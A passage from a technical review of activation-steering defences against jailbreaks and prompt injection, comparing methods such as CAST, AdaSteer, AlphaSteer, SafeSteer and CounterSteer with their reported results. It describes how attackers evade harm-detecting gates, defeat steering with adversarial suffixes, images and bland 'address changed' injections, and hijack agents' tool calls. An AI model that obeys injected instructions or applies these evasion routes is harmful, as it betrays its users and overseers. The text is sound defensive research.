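where μ is the average coordinate value at that layer for 400 harmful requests. The region that ABD enforces is therefore the one where the model normally recognises harm and refuses. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so x′ always stays within α of μ. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, a deviation of 0.2 stays at about 0.2, while a deviation of 5 shrinks to 1.97. Small deviations survive only if αβ is close to 1. With the values at which Gao and colleagues start their search, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula halves them.

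An automated search chooses the settings, the layers to edit and the share of coordinates to edit. Its objective rewards a high defence rate and, with less weight, editing fewer layers. The search chose mostly early and middle layers, such as layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B, which each have 32 layers. In Vicuna-13B, it chose nine of the 40 layers.

The next table gives defence rates on 50 harmful requests.

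| Attack | Vicuna-7B, before → after (%) | Llama-2-7B, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | 4 → 100 | 50 → 100 |
| Evolved readable prompts | 6 → 44 | 98 → 100 |
| Rewriting by another model | 30 → 76 | 72 → 92 |
| Nested fictional scenes | 10 → 58 | 74 → 100 |

Gao and colleagues report an average defence rate of "over 98%". Llama-2-7B reaches 98.4% if the average includes plain harmful requests, but Vicuna-7B averages only 69.5% over the four attacks. In a larger test with about 520 requests and six attacks, Vicuna-7B averaged 86.5%, again including plain requests. Evolved prompts still succeeded about 79% of the time. The researchers suggest that ABD depends on earlier safety training, which Llama-2 had and Vicuna lacked.

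The search for settings may also have favoured suffix attacks. It used harmful requests that all had the same suffix, and ABD's best results on Vicuna are against suffix attacks. Gao and colleagues do not report testing an attack optimised against the edited model. They also count any reply that contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a successful defence, even if harmful content follows.

The claim that ABD reduces general ability by less than 2% is better supported. With ABD, Vicuna-7B's average quality score on 1,000 varied instructions rose from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5, and each query took about 0.01 seconds longer. That test doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is the most likely harm from this kind of defence.

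*BarrierSteer* (2026) replaces the fixed limits with a curved boundary that a classifier learns from safe and unsafe activations. It then corrects each token's activation towards the safe side. The paper reports large reductions in attack success on four model families, without the excess refusals it found in fixed-direction steering.

### ASTRA: steering away from an attacked image

If a chatbot accepts images, an attacker can also perturb an image so that the model complies with a harmful request typed beside it. Refusal vectors computed from text give only partial protection against this attack. When Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) tested one on Qwen2-VL-7B in *Steering Away from Harm*, the average attack success rate fell from 71% to 34%. Their own method, ASTRA, computes its steering direction from attacked images and reduced the rate to 11%.

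Only some of an attacked image's tokens contribute to the attack. To find them, ASTRA hides a random subset of the tokens 96 times and records how likely the model is to begin its reply with "Sure" each time. It then fits a linear model to score each token's effect on that likelihood, and picks the 15 highest-scoring tokens. The steering vector is the activation with the whole image minus the activation with those 15 tokens hidden, averaged over 16 attacked images. This is another difference in means, but it points towards compliance, so the defender subtracts it. When the vector was computed from whole images instead, attacks on Qwen2-VL succeeded 40% of the time.

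ASTRA edits one layer, number 14 in the 7-billion-parameter model and number 20 in the two 13-billion-parameter models, and only for the tokens that the model generates. How much it subtracts depends on the input:

h′ = h − α · max(cos(h − h₀, v) · ‖h‖, 0) · v/‖v‖,

where v is the steering vector and h₀ is the average activation for ordinary images. Suppose v = (0, 1), h₀ = (6, 5) and α = 0.3. An attacked input at (6, 8) lies directly along v from the average and has length 10, so ASTRA subtracts 3 and returns it to (6, 5). A harmless input at (8, 5) has no component along v relative to the average, so it stays where it is. Without h₀ in the formula, the harmless input would move by 1.5.

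Wang and colleagues tested this defence against attackers who did not know about it and against attackers who had the model, the vector and every setting. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over perturbation budgets of 16/255, 32/255, 64/255 and no limit.

| Model | No defence (%) | ASTRA, defence-unaware attack (%) | ASTRA, defence-aware attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 48.6 | 11.7 | 18.6 |
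| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 54.3 | 10.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.5 | 11.2 | 61.6 |

The paper concludes that ASTRA still gives robust protection "in most cases". That is fair for MiniGPT-4, which keeps about four-fifths of the gain, but LLaVA keeps half, and Qwen2-VL, the newest of the three, keeps only about a sixth.

The vector also helped against attacks that were not used to build it. On LLaVA, the success rate of text-suffix attacks fell from 92.7% to 14.6%. On Qwen2-VL, when the attacker wrote the harmful request as text inside the image, the success rate fell only from 38.8% to 33.8%.

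The defense barely changed the models' ordinary ability. Scores on MM-Vet, a test of open questions about images, fell from 49.1 to 48.7 for Qwen2-VL and from 32.6 to 30.6 for LLaVA, and rose slightly for MiniGPT-4. None of the three models refused more requests than before from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. Subtracting an attack direction only where it is present avoids the false refusals that a fixed refusal vector causes.

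### Newer models

TERM, a method from Dang and colleagues in November 2026, multiplies what one layer adds to the residual stream by a factor between −1 and 1, without using a steering direction. The factor falls when the layer's attention remains more spread out during the reply than it was over the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, TERM raised the defence rate over seven attacks from 38.1% to 97.0% and lowered false refusals from 5.6% to 1.4%. The method depends on reversing the layer's contribution, because the defence rate was 41.7% when Dang and colleagues allowed only factors from 0 to 1.

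The gains on newer models vary widely and are often small.

| Model | Defence rate, before → after (%) | False refusals, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 42.7 → 63.3 | 8.7 → 11.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.6 → 87.0 | 12.6 → 12.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7 → 68.4 | 4.7 → 4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0 → 84.6 | 2.0 → 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.6 → 95.6 | 7.8 → 7.7 |

Qwen3.5-9B already blocks nearly all of these attacks without help, so it has little room to improve on this test. Qwen3-8B had much more room to improve but gained less than 2 points. Dang and colleagues leave defence-aware attacks to future work.

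In models that reason in writing before they answer, refusal depends on the text of the reasoning as well as on the activations. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) took 100 harmful requests that such models refuse and steered the activations towards compliance. Steering had less effect when the written reasoning stayed fixed than when the model rewrote it under steering. Reasoning written under steering also made the model more compliant after the steering had stopped. The experiment steered away from refusal. If the same holds for steering towards it, a defender would have to steer while the model is reasoning, because steering only the final answer would leave a jailbroken chain of thought in place.

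## Deciding when and how strongly to steer

Steering every prompt with the same strength can stop jailbreaks but make a model much worse at ordinary tasks. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added the same refusal vector to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on every prompt. The model then refused every jailbreak from seven kinds of attack, but the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered fell from 92% to 4%. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 72% of the XSTest questions, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 96% to 1%.

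A smaller dose does less damage but misses some attacks. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, where the model refuses above a projection of 4, a dose of 0.3 stops the jailbreak and still lets the model answer the yoga question. A jailbreak with a projection of 1 would need a dose above 0.6, but that dose raises the yoga question's projection from 1.4 to over 4.4, so the model refuses it too. The remedy is to make the dose depend on the input.

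### CAST: a switch

The simplest such rule turns steering on or off. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, which uses one vector to detect harmful prompts and another to cause refusal. For the first, the condition vector c, they collected 4,050 harmful prompts of 45 kinds and as many ordinary instructions. They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and took the first principal component. The refusal vector v comes from ordinary instructions followed by the opening words of either a refusal or a willing answer. The edit is

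h′ = h + f·αv, where f = 1 if cos(h, proj_c h) > θ and f = 0 otherwise.

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c. The cosine works out as |c·h| / (‖c‖‖h‖), so the gate measures what share of the activation lies along c and ignores its length. (In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through tanh, which alters the value.)

An automated search tries different layers and thresholds, with steering triggered either above or below the threshold, and keeps the combination that best separates the training prompts. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model built on Llama 3, the selected rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. For the smaller of two Qwen 1.5 models, it was to steer when the similarity at layer 8 is above 0.031. CAST checks the condition once, as the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST adds v at later layers for every token of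 the reply.

In the two-coordinate example, such a gate can separate the jailbreak at (3, 1) from the Python question at (1, 2.5), which no fixed dose could do. Their cosines with c = (1, 0) are 0.95 and 0.37, so a gate with a threshold of 0.8 would steer only the jailbreak.

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful requests and 500 ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage that each model refused without steering, with steering on every prompt, and with the gate.

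| Model | Harmful: none / always / gated | Harmless: none / always / gated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 100 / 90.7 | 0.0 / 96.4 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 77.1 / 69.8 | 0.6 / 46.0 / 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 / 93.3 / 86.2 | 5.2 / 89.6 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 / 99.3 / 88.2 | 0.2 / 94.8 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 98.0 / 83.3 | 1.0 / 91.8 / 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 84.4 / 86.7 | 3.0 / 80.6 / 3.2 |
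| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 / 99.1 / 83.3 | 2.4 / 98.6 / 3.0 |

The gate prevents nearly all the needless refusals and keeps most of the protection. But the test was easy, because the harmful requests were not jailbreaks and the harmless ones, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro, sounded nothing like harmful requests.

Two later studies tested CAST on jailbreaks and got very different results. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, found that it barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, which blocked 42.0% of attacks with CAST and 41.4% without. Sheng and colleagues, using mostly the same kinds of attack, found that CAST raised the same model's defence rate from 20.6% to 67.3%. With their version, though, all three models they tested scored zero on two sets of maths problems, because most of the maths prompts fell on the harmful side of the threshold. If their version steered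 more readily, that would explain both the better protection and the maths failures. The maths results also suggest that the threshold search can choose a value that works badly for kinds of prompt missing from its training data.

### AdaSteer: two doses for each input

AdaSteer replaces the switch with two doses that vary continuously, one towards refusal and one towards compliance:

h′ = h + λ_r v_r + λ_c v_c.

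It sets them by measuring the activation along two directions. The rejection direction d_r is the average activation of harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the average for harmful prompts that it answers. The harmfulness direction d_h is the average for harmless prompts that the model answers minus, again, the average for harmful prompts that it answers. Despite its name, d_h points towards harmlessness. If μ is the average for the answered harmful prompts, an input's positions are

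pos_r = (h − μ)·d_r and pos_h = (h − μ)·d_h.

What Zhao and colleagues call the Rejection Law is that inputs further against d_r need a larger λ_r before the model refuses. That is what one would expect if refusal begins at a threshold along d_r, since an input further from the threshold needs a longer push. Their Harmfulness Law is that jailbreaks lie towards the harmful end of d_h and harmless requests towards the other end, where λ_c should be larger. The method turns each law into a formula:

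λ_r = w_r pos_r + b_r and λ_c = w_c pos_h + b_c,

with upper and lower limits on both doses. Zhao and colleagues describe this as logistic regression, but the formulas are straight lines. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fitted the first line to just 15 harmful prompts that the model had answered. They then adjusted both lines using four jailbreak prompts that were not in the final test and a set of harmless requests that models often refuse.

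The next table shows average positions and doses in Llama-3.1-8B for inputs that the undefended model answers.

| Input | pos_r | λ_r | pos_h | λ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks: evolved readable prompts | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| Jailbreaks: suffix search | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding (XSTest) | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |
| Everyday instructions (AlpacaEval) | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |

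The activations of everyday instructions are further from refusal than those of suffix attacks, so the first formula alone pushes them slightly harder towards refusal. The second steering term offsets this because it is large for harmless inputs and close to zero for jailbreaks. When Zhao and colleagues removed it, Llama answered only 74% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, down from 98%, while its defence rate hardly changed.

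AdaSteer's two steering vectors, v_r and v_c, may lie along a single line. As printed, the formula for v_c takes the part of d_h that lies along d_r, so at each layer v_c is a multiple of v_r. On that reading, AdaSteer uses the harmfulness direction to measure the input but moves the activation only towards or away from refusal. This fits an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues replaced v_c with v_r reversed, and Llama still blocked 92.1% of jailbreaks and answered 95.2% of the harmless requests.

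### AlphaSteer: a correction that vanishes on harmless inputs

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ, so that the edit is

h′ = h + λΔh.

The aim is to choose Δ so that Δh is zero for harmless prompts and equals the refusal vector r for harmful ones. Let H_b be a matrix whose columns are the activations of harmless prompts. The first requirement is

ΔH_b = 0,

which means that every row of Δ must be perpendicular to every harmless activation. The vectors x that satisfy xᵀH_b = 0 form the null space of H_b (strictly, its left null space), so the rows of Δ must come from there.

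Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, which makes H_b unwieldy, so they work with the smaller matrix H_bH_bᵀ. It has the same null space. If xᵀH_b = 0, then xᵀH_bH_bᵀ = 0. Conversely, if xᵀH_bH_bᵀ = 0, multiplying by x on the right gives ‖H_bᵀx‖² = 0, so xᵀH_b = 0. The eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ with eigenvalue zero therefore span the null space. If the columns of U are an orthonormal set of these eigenvectors, then P = UUᵀ is the projection onto the null space, and PH_b = 0. Any matrix of the form Δ = MP then satisfies ΔH_b = MPH_b = 0, as required.

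That leaves M free to handle harmful prompts. If H_m holds their activations and every column of R is the refusal vector r, the defender chooses M to minimise

‖MPH_m − R‖² + β‖MP‖²,

where β discourages large corrections. This is ordinary regularised least squares, so it has an exact solution and needs no gradient descent.

The example needs a third coordinate because in two dimensions the yoga and Python questions span the space and leave no null space. Suppose they are at (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2.5, 0), the jailbreak is at (3, 1, 2), and r = (3, 4, 0). The null space is then the third axis, so P sets the first two coordinates to zero. Without the penalty β, the least-squares fit gives Δh = (h₃/2)r. The harmless questions have h₃ = 0, so they don't move. The jailbreak moves by r to (6, 5, 2), which raises its projection on the refusal direction from 2.6 to 7.6, and the model refuses.

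Because every column of R is the same vector, the solution always has the form Δ = rwᵀ for some vector w, and the edit becomes h′ = h + λ(w·h)r. At each layer, AlphaSteer is therefore ordinary steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the activation.

Real activations rarely leave an exact null space, so Sheng and colleagues take the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues and treat those eigenvalues as zero. A larger share gives more protection but makes the model less useful. Raising it from 10% to 99% increased the share of jailbreaks Llama blocked from 82% to 99%, but reduced the share of XSTest prompts it answered from 93% to 78% and its GSM8K score from 81% to 33%. The harmless prompts must also cover what users will ask. With 3,000 of them instead of 14,000, the average score on four tests of usefulness fell from 67.3 to 52.9. Leaving out only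 the maths prompts did little harm to maths scores, so the prompts don't need to cover every subject.

The table shows each paper's reported results for its own method, averaged over seven kinds of attack. A needless refusal is a failure to fully answer a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

| Method | Model | Defence rate, before → after (%) | Needless refusals, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
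| AdaSteer | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6 → 91.9 | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| AdaSteer | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 → 91.7 | 5.0 → 8.9 |
| AdaSteer | Gemma-2-9B | 30.3 → 85.9 | 13.8 → 7.2 |
| AlphaSteer | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.4 → 92.7 | 7.6 → 8.8 |
| AlphaSteer | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 97.3 | 2.8 → 4.4 |
| AlphaSteer | Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 → 98.1 | 18.0 → 20.8 |

The defence rates are averages of the scores for individual attacks, because each paper's printed average for undefended Llama is lower than the average of its own scores. The two methods faced different attack prompts and different harmless requests, so they cannot be ranked from the table. Both raise defence rates far more than needless refusals. AdaSteer reduces needless refusals on two models but increases them on Qwen, where Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction did not clearly separate jailbreaks from harmless requests.

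AlphaSteer did less well when another group re-implemented it. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) sets the steering strength separately for each token and reports a better trade-off on three models than its re-implementation of AlphaSteer. AlphaSteer lost the most performance on Qwen2.5-7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found almost no loss.

### SafeSteer: scaling by estimated risk

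*SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a method for chatbots that accept images, trains a separate classifier to set the steering strength. It first runs each input with and without a safety reminder, a prefix beginning "As an AI assistant", and takes the difference between the two activations as the raw steering vector. It then strengthens the part of this vector that lies in a small "safety subspace", found from the main directions of many earlier raw vectors, and weakens the rest. A five-dimensional subspace worked best.

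The classifier reads the last token's activations at several layers and estimates the probability p that the input is malicious. The dose is

α = α₀(2p − 1).

SafeSteer sets the steering strength α according to p, the classifier's estimate of the probability that an input is malicious. α is 0.8α₀ at p = 0.9, zero at p = 0.5, and −0.8α₀ at p = 0.1, where the negative value pushes the model away from caution. The edit scales the steering vector to the length of the activation, then multiplies it by α. An input with p = 0 therefore moves as far as one with p = 1, but in the opposite direction. Zeng and colleagues use α₀ = 1 for LLaVA-v1.5. When α is positive, SafeSteer also adds a safety prefix.

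Across eight kinds of malicious input, with 40 examples of each, the attack success rate fell from 62.8% to 5.9% on LLaVA-v1.5, from 23.8% to 1.9% on MiniGPT-4, and from 24.4% to 3.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. Zeng and colleagues measured usefulness with MM-Vet, where the three models' scores went from 28.1 to 29.8, 23.3 to 23.0, and 52.6 to 52.5, respectively. MM-Vet asks ordinary questions about images, so these scores don't measure how often the models needlessly refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The classifier's near-perfect accuracy has the same limitation, because the researchers tested how well it distinguished MM-Vet questions from jailbreaks.

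### Attacks that look harmless to the gate

All these methods avoid steering when an input's activations look harmless. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that a gate that decides whether to steer by reading a single layer cannot act on an attack whose activations look harmless at that layer. Suppose the gate steers only when an activation is further than some distance τ from a region of known harmless activations. An attack that keeps its activations within τ of that region never triggers the gate, so the model behaves as if it had no defence. Checking again at every token of the reply does not help while the activations stay within that distance.

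In November 2026, Mitra withdrew all of the paper's experimental results because of errors in the evaluation code, but kept this argument as theory. The experiments were meant to show that prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, is an attack of this kind. The printed proof still relies on that claim. Without it, the argument shows only that a gate will miss such attacks if they exist, which follows almost directly from the definition of the gate.

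It is unclear how easily an attacker can find a prompt that the gate classifies as harmless but that still gets a harmful answer. The later layers compute the start of the reply from the activations of all the tokens at the layer the gate reads, so if those activations exactly matched a harmless request's, the reply would start the same way. An attack that evades the gate and changes the reply from its first word must therefore produce activations that differ from a harmless request's in some way the gate ignores.

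These gates discard most of the information in the activations. CAST reduces the prompt to one cosine, and AlphaSteer reduces each activation to one number, w·h. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, fixing w·h leaves 4,095 dimensions free. However, an attacker can change the activations only by rewording the prompt, which must still convey the harmful request. In the three-coordinate example, an attacker might find a wording that moves the jailbreak from (3, 1, 2) to (3, 1, 0.4). AlphaSteer's dose would then fall from 1 to 0.2, the projection would reach only 3.6, and the model would answer. But if the model needs the third coordinate to understand the request, the new wording would make the attack fail.

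The evidence is mixed. The adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied made harmful requests look almost harmless along the refusal direction, so an attack can evade a single linear measurement without being optimised to do so. But when Sheng and colleagues ran a suffix search with full access to AlphaSteer, 95.5% of attacks on Llama still failed after 200 steps, compared with 57.5% without a defence. They attribute this to AlphaSteer's "more complex geometry". The geometry at any one layer is simple, since the dose is linear, but AlphaSteer edits several layers, so an attack has to keep the dose low at all of them. The search optimised only for a compliant reply. A more direct test of Mitra's argument would also penalise w·h at every edited layer and run for longer.

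SafeSteer's classifier reads several layers too, so Mitra's single-layer argument does not strictly apply to it. But fooling it could have worse consequences, because a jailbreak it scored as harmless would receive a negative dose, which would push the model towards answering.

As a remedy, Mitra proposes reading the activations during the first few tokens of the reply and stopping the model if they look harmful. An attack could in principle get past this gate too by looking harmless. But by then a jailbroken model has begun to comply, and compliance may be harder to disguise than a prompt. The withdrawal covers the tests of this remedy too.

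### Steering every input

If the defender steers every input, attackers gain nothing by making an input look harmless, but they can still succeed by overcoming the shift in activations. In the suffix search by Sheng and colleagues, a refusal vector applied to every input resisted 79.5% of attacks, less than AlphaSteer did. The test covered one model, and the paper does not report the vector's strength, but the result gives no sign that AlphaSteer's gate was the weaker choice.

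When a defense is applied to every input, any loss of quality affects every user. When Zeng and colleagues added their safety prefix to every input on LLaVA-v1.5, the attack success rate fell from 62.8% to 21.2%, but the MM-Vet score dropped from 28.1 to 9.2. Adding the prefix only when the classifier flagged an input gave the same attack success rate and an MM-Vet score of 27.8. An edit that is always on, such as CounterSteer's for injected instructions, has to reduce performance on ordinary inputs much less than this prefix did.

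The balance also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and Hermes 2 Pro refuses at the rates Lee and colleagues measured. It would refuse 83 harmful requests and about 2,400 harmless ones with CAST's gate, compared with 98 harmful and about 91,700 harmless ones with steering always on.

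## Stopping injected instructions in tool results

Steering towards refusal is a poor defence against indirect prompt injection, because the injected instruction is often harmless in itself. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of an instruction to display an advertisement. Similarly, a request to email a summary to a certain address, which is ordinary from a user, is an attack when it comes from a web page. The defender therefore needs an activation direction that separates instructions the model will follow from text it will treat as data.

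Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, looks for such a direction and subtracts it from every tool result that an agent reads, without using a gate.

### How models represent instructions

Chat models receive text wrapped in role tags, which mark it as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether activations follow these tags. They wrapped the same passages of web text in different tags and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to tell the tags apart. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put real users' messages inside tool tags. In four models, the probes still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, so the way a message is written seems to outweigh its tag.

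Ye and colleagues also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file, presenting the same command in many ways. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text and 70% when it rated the command most like user text.

Russinovich proposes that a model's activations differ in a consistent direction between injections it goes on to obey and injections it ignores. Subtracting this behavioural direction should stop the model from obeying the injected text while leaving the text's information usable. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the behavioural direction overlapped with the direction for user text, and steering along the user-text direction alone changed how often attacks succeeded. On Qwen3-30B, steering along the user-text direction made no difference, but steering along the behavioural direction worked. A single direction based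 on role confusion therefore can't be used for every model, and Russinovich searches for a new direction for each one.

### The five-step recipe

The search begins with paired episodes in which an agent reads a tool result containing an instruction. Russinovich varies the instruction's claimed authority, from none to an explicit statement that it replaces earlier instructions. He also varies its voice, the action it requests, and whether the user has told the agent to follow instructions in the document. He records the residual stream over the injected text, averages it across tokens, and subtracts the average for closely matched episodes so that the document's topic does not influence the result.

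The model follows some injected instructions and not others. At each layer, the candidate direction is the difference between the mean activations for these two groups, calculated the same way as the refusal direction.

Russinovich then screens the candidate directions. He computes each direction from separate parts of the data and checks that the results agree, using a cosine of 0.70 as the reference value. He also leaves out one level of claimed authority and checks whether the direction can separate obeyed from resisted injections at that level. He measures this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen obeyed injection scores higher than a randomly chosen resisted one, where 0.5 is chance. Screening only ranks the candidates. Russinovich kept the direction for GLM-4.5-Air, which had a cosine of only 0.31–0.33, because it passed the later tests.

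The fourth step tests whether the candidate direction affects how often the model obeys injections. Subtracting it must make the model obey fewer injections, and adding it must make the model obey more, without stopping the model from using its tools. Adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.5% to 82.7% on GLM-4.5-Air. Gemma-4-31B already obeyed every injection in this test, so Russinovich could confirm only the effect of subtraction on that model. The step eliminated one direction that had separated attacks cleanly during screening, because attack success was 29.9% with steering along it and 30.3% without. A direction that detects attacks well may therefore have no influence on whether they succeed.

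In the final step, Russinovich refits the direction on the full set of examples, chooses the layers and dose, and applies this edit:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖.

Here d is the direction, scaled to length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the fitting activations along d, and α is the dose. The fraction has length 1, so multiplying it by ‖h‖ restores the activation's original length, and the edit changes only the activation's direction.

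Suppose d = (0, 1) and ασ = 3. Subtraction moves an injected token from (4, 3) to (4, 0), and rescaling to its original length of 5 moves it to (5, 0), which has no component along d. An ordinary token at (4, 0) moves to (4, −3) and then, after rescaling, to (3.2, −2.4). The edit rotates both tokens by the same angle, even though the ordinary token had no component along d to remove.

CounterSteer edits the activations of every token in a tool result, only while the model processes the prompt, at three layers (for example, layers 12, 16 and 20 of gpt-oss-20b). It doesn't edit the user's messages or the tokens the model generates, although the generated tokens draw on the edited activations through attention. An input without a tool result therefore runs exactly as before, and CounterSteer doesn't protect against injected instructions in text that a user pastes from a web page. Processing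 a prompt took 0.181 seconds with the edit and 0.182 without.

### Results on five models

Russinovich tested two kinds of attack. In a tool hijack, the agent makes a call the attacker chose, such as sending an email the user didn't request. In parameter manipulation, the agent makes the call the user wanted but fills in an argument from the attacker, such as the wrong recipient.

He ran both on his own single-turn tests, using held-out examples and one attempt per test set. He also used 180 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks in simulated settings such as banking and travel. Benign utility is the defended agent's performance on tasks without an attack, as a percentage of the undefended agent's performance.

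| Model | Single-turn attack success, before → after (%) | AgentDojo attack success, before → after (%) | Benign utility on AgentDojo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98 → 0–13.5 | 47.5 → 7.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100 → 0–17.3 | 48.9 → 7.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96 → 0–3.8 | 23.9 → 0.6 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81 → 1.9 | 22.2 → 5.6 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 → 3.8 | 10.0 → 5.0 | 100 |

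The single-turn columns omit some poor results. On Llama-3.1-8B, no dose gave a usable defence against manipulated arguments in web pages, where every attack on the undefended model succeeded. On GLM-4.5-Air, tool hijacks spread over several turns still succeeded 78.1% of the time, down from 94.8%. Llama's perfect score for benign utility also means little, because the undefended model completed only about a quarter of the AgentDojo tasks.

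All 14 of the AgentDojo attacks that still worked on gpt-oss-20b came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions in retrieved content. In the other 141 cases, successful attacks fell from 55 to zero. Russinovich regards attacks on the first kind of task as out of scope, since obeying the content is arguably what the user asked for. He drew this distinction after looking at the failures, but applied it using a fixed rule based only on the user's prompt.

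The utility figure for gpt-oss-20b is 94.4% if differences in the type of space or dash are ignored, and 85.2% otherwise. Steering sometimes changed an ordinary space into a different Unicode space, which made AgentDojo mark the answer wrong.

Losses were larger when the model had to reason closely about edited text. Russinovich gave gpt-oss-20b questions from standard tests inside tool results. Its score on GSM8K's maths problems stayed at 91.2%, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 70.2%. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, fell from 67.2% to 52.0%. The IFEval drop is unsurprising because the edit is meant to stop the model from obeying text in tool results.

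Much of the loss in benign performance seems to come from the size of the edit rather than its direction. In an early AgentDojo run, the fitted direction lowered benign performance by 14.5 percentage points, while two random directions of the same size lowered it by 21.8 and 27.3. A large edit can also stop some attacks whatever its direction. On the data used for fitting, attack success under random directions ranged from 0% to 47.7%. In one comparison on other data, attack success was 2.6% with the fitted direction and 19.1% with a matched random one, but Russinovich tried too few random directions for statistical significance. The two-way test is better evidence that the direction itself matters, because adding the fitted direction made models more obedient and adding random ones did not.

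### Attacks built against the defence

AutoDojo, an automated attacker, rewrites each injection over six rounds while testing it on the defended agent. CounterSteer reduced AutoDojo's success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, but only from 37.7% to 30.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. Russinovich did not run adaptive attacks on the other two models.

On gpt-oss-20b, AutoDojo's starting texts already succeeded 14.7% of the time, and rewriting them added less than 3 points. The defence was weakest on banking tasks, where 45.8% of attacks still succeeded. The text that succeeded there was a false line item in a bill the user had asked the agent to pay. It contained no instruction, so a defence against injected instructions had little to suppress.

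Russinovich also gave an attacker the exact steering vector and dose for gpt-oss-20b. The attacker used gradients to search for a suffix that would produce a tool hijack despite the edit, and succeeded on 2 of 52 examples (95% confidence interval about 1% to 13%). The attacker changed only the suffix and ran one search per example, so a broader search might succeed more often. The same attack on Qwen3-30B was inconclusive.

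A larger test replayed attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to hijack an email assistant. None of the 2,052 attempts worked against gpt-oss-20b with the defence, but only 128 worked without it. The competitors had written the attacks to defeat other models.

An attacker could also look for wording that makes the injected instruction's activations longer, because subtracting a fixed vector turns a long activation through a smaller angle than a short one. Lengthening the activations by 25% would have the same effect as dividing the dose by 1.25. When Russinovich divided the dose by 1.25, the success rate of parameter manipulation in web pages rose from 9.6% to 59.6%. But none of his 14 ways of rewriting the text lengthened the instruction's activations by more than 0.6%. He did not test text optimised to have a small component along the steering direction.

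### Arguments chosen by the attacker

CounterSteer's main weakness is parameter manipulation. For each of 18 examples, Russinovich tried 24 wordings of the injection, combining six levels of authority with four voices. At least one wording defeated CounterSteer on 3 of the 18 examples for tool hijacks and on 13 of the 18 for parameter manipulation. The abstract's description of parameter manipulation as "only partially resisted (13 of 18)" could easily be misread, because the defence failed on 13 examples and held on five.

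The defence still helped. The same search broke all 18 examples on the undefended model, and the defence reduced the success rate of a single attempt from 70.8% to 30.3%. These figures count any manipulation of the targeted argument as a success. When only delivery of the attacker's exact text counts, the search broke one example with the defence and three without.

Some of the most successful injections were worded as bland corrections, such as a notice that an address has changed. Russinovich had fitted the direction mainly on authoritative-sounding instructions, and a bland correction doesn't sound very authoritative. CounterSteer reduced the success of authoritative wordings by 65–79%, but reduced the success of a bare instruction by only 34%.

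He then used linear probes to find where the model's choice could be predicted. Probes on the injected text barely predicted whether the model would adopt the attacker's argument (AUC 0.527). At positions between the injected text and the start of the reply, the AUC ranged from 0.447 to 0.526. It rose to 0.824–0.903 while the model was writing the argument. By then the model had usually quoted the injected sentence in its written reasoning and adopted it. In a typical case, the attacker's value appeared about 1,300 characters into the output.

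Russinovich concludes that the model makes this decision while it reasons. The probe results support a narrower claim, that the decision becomes linearly readable at that stage. The model always chose the most probable next token, so its reply depended almost entirely on the prompt. The prompt's activations must therefore contain the information that leads to the decision, in a form these probes could not detect.

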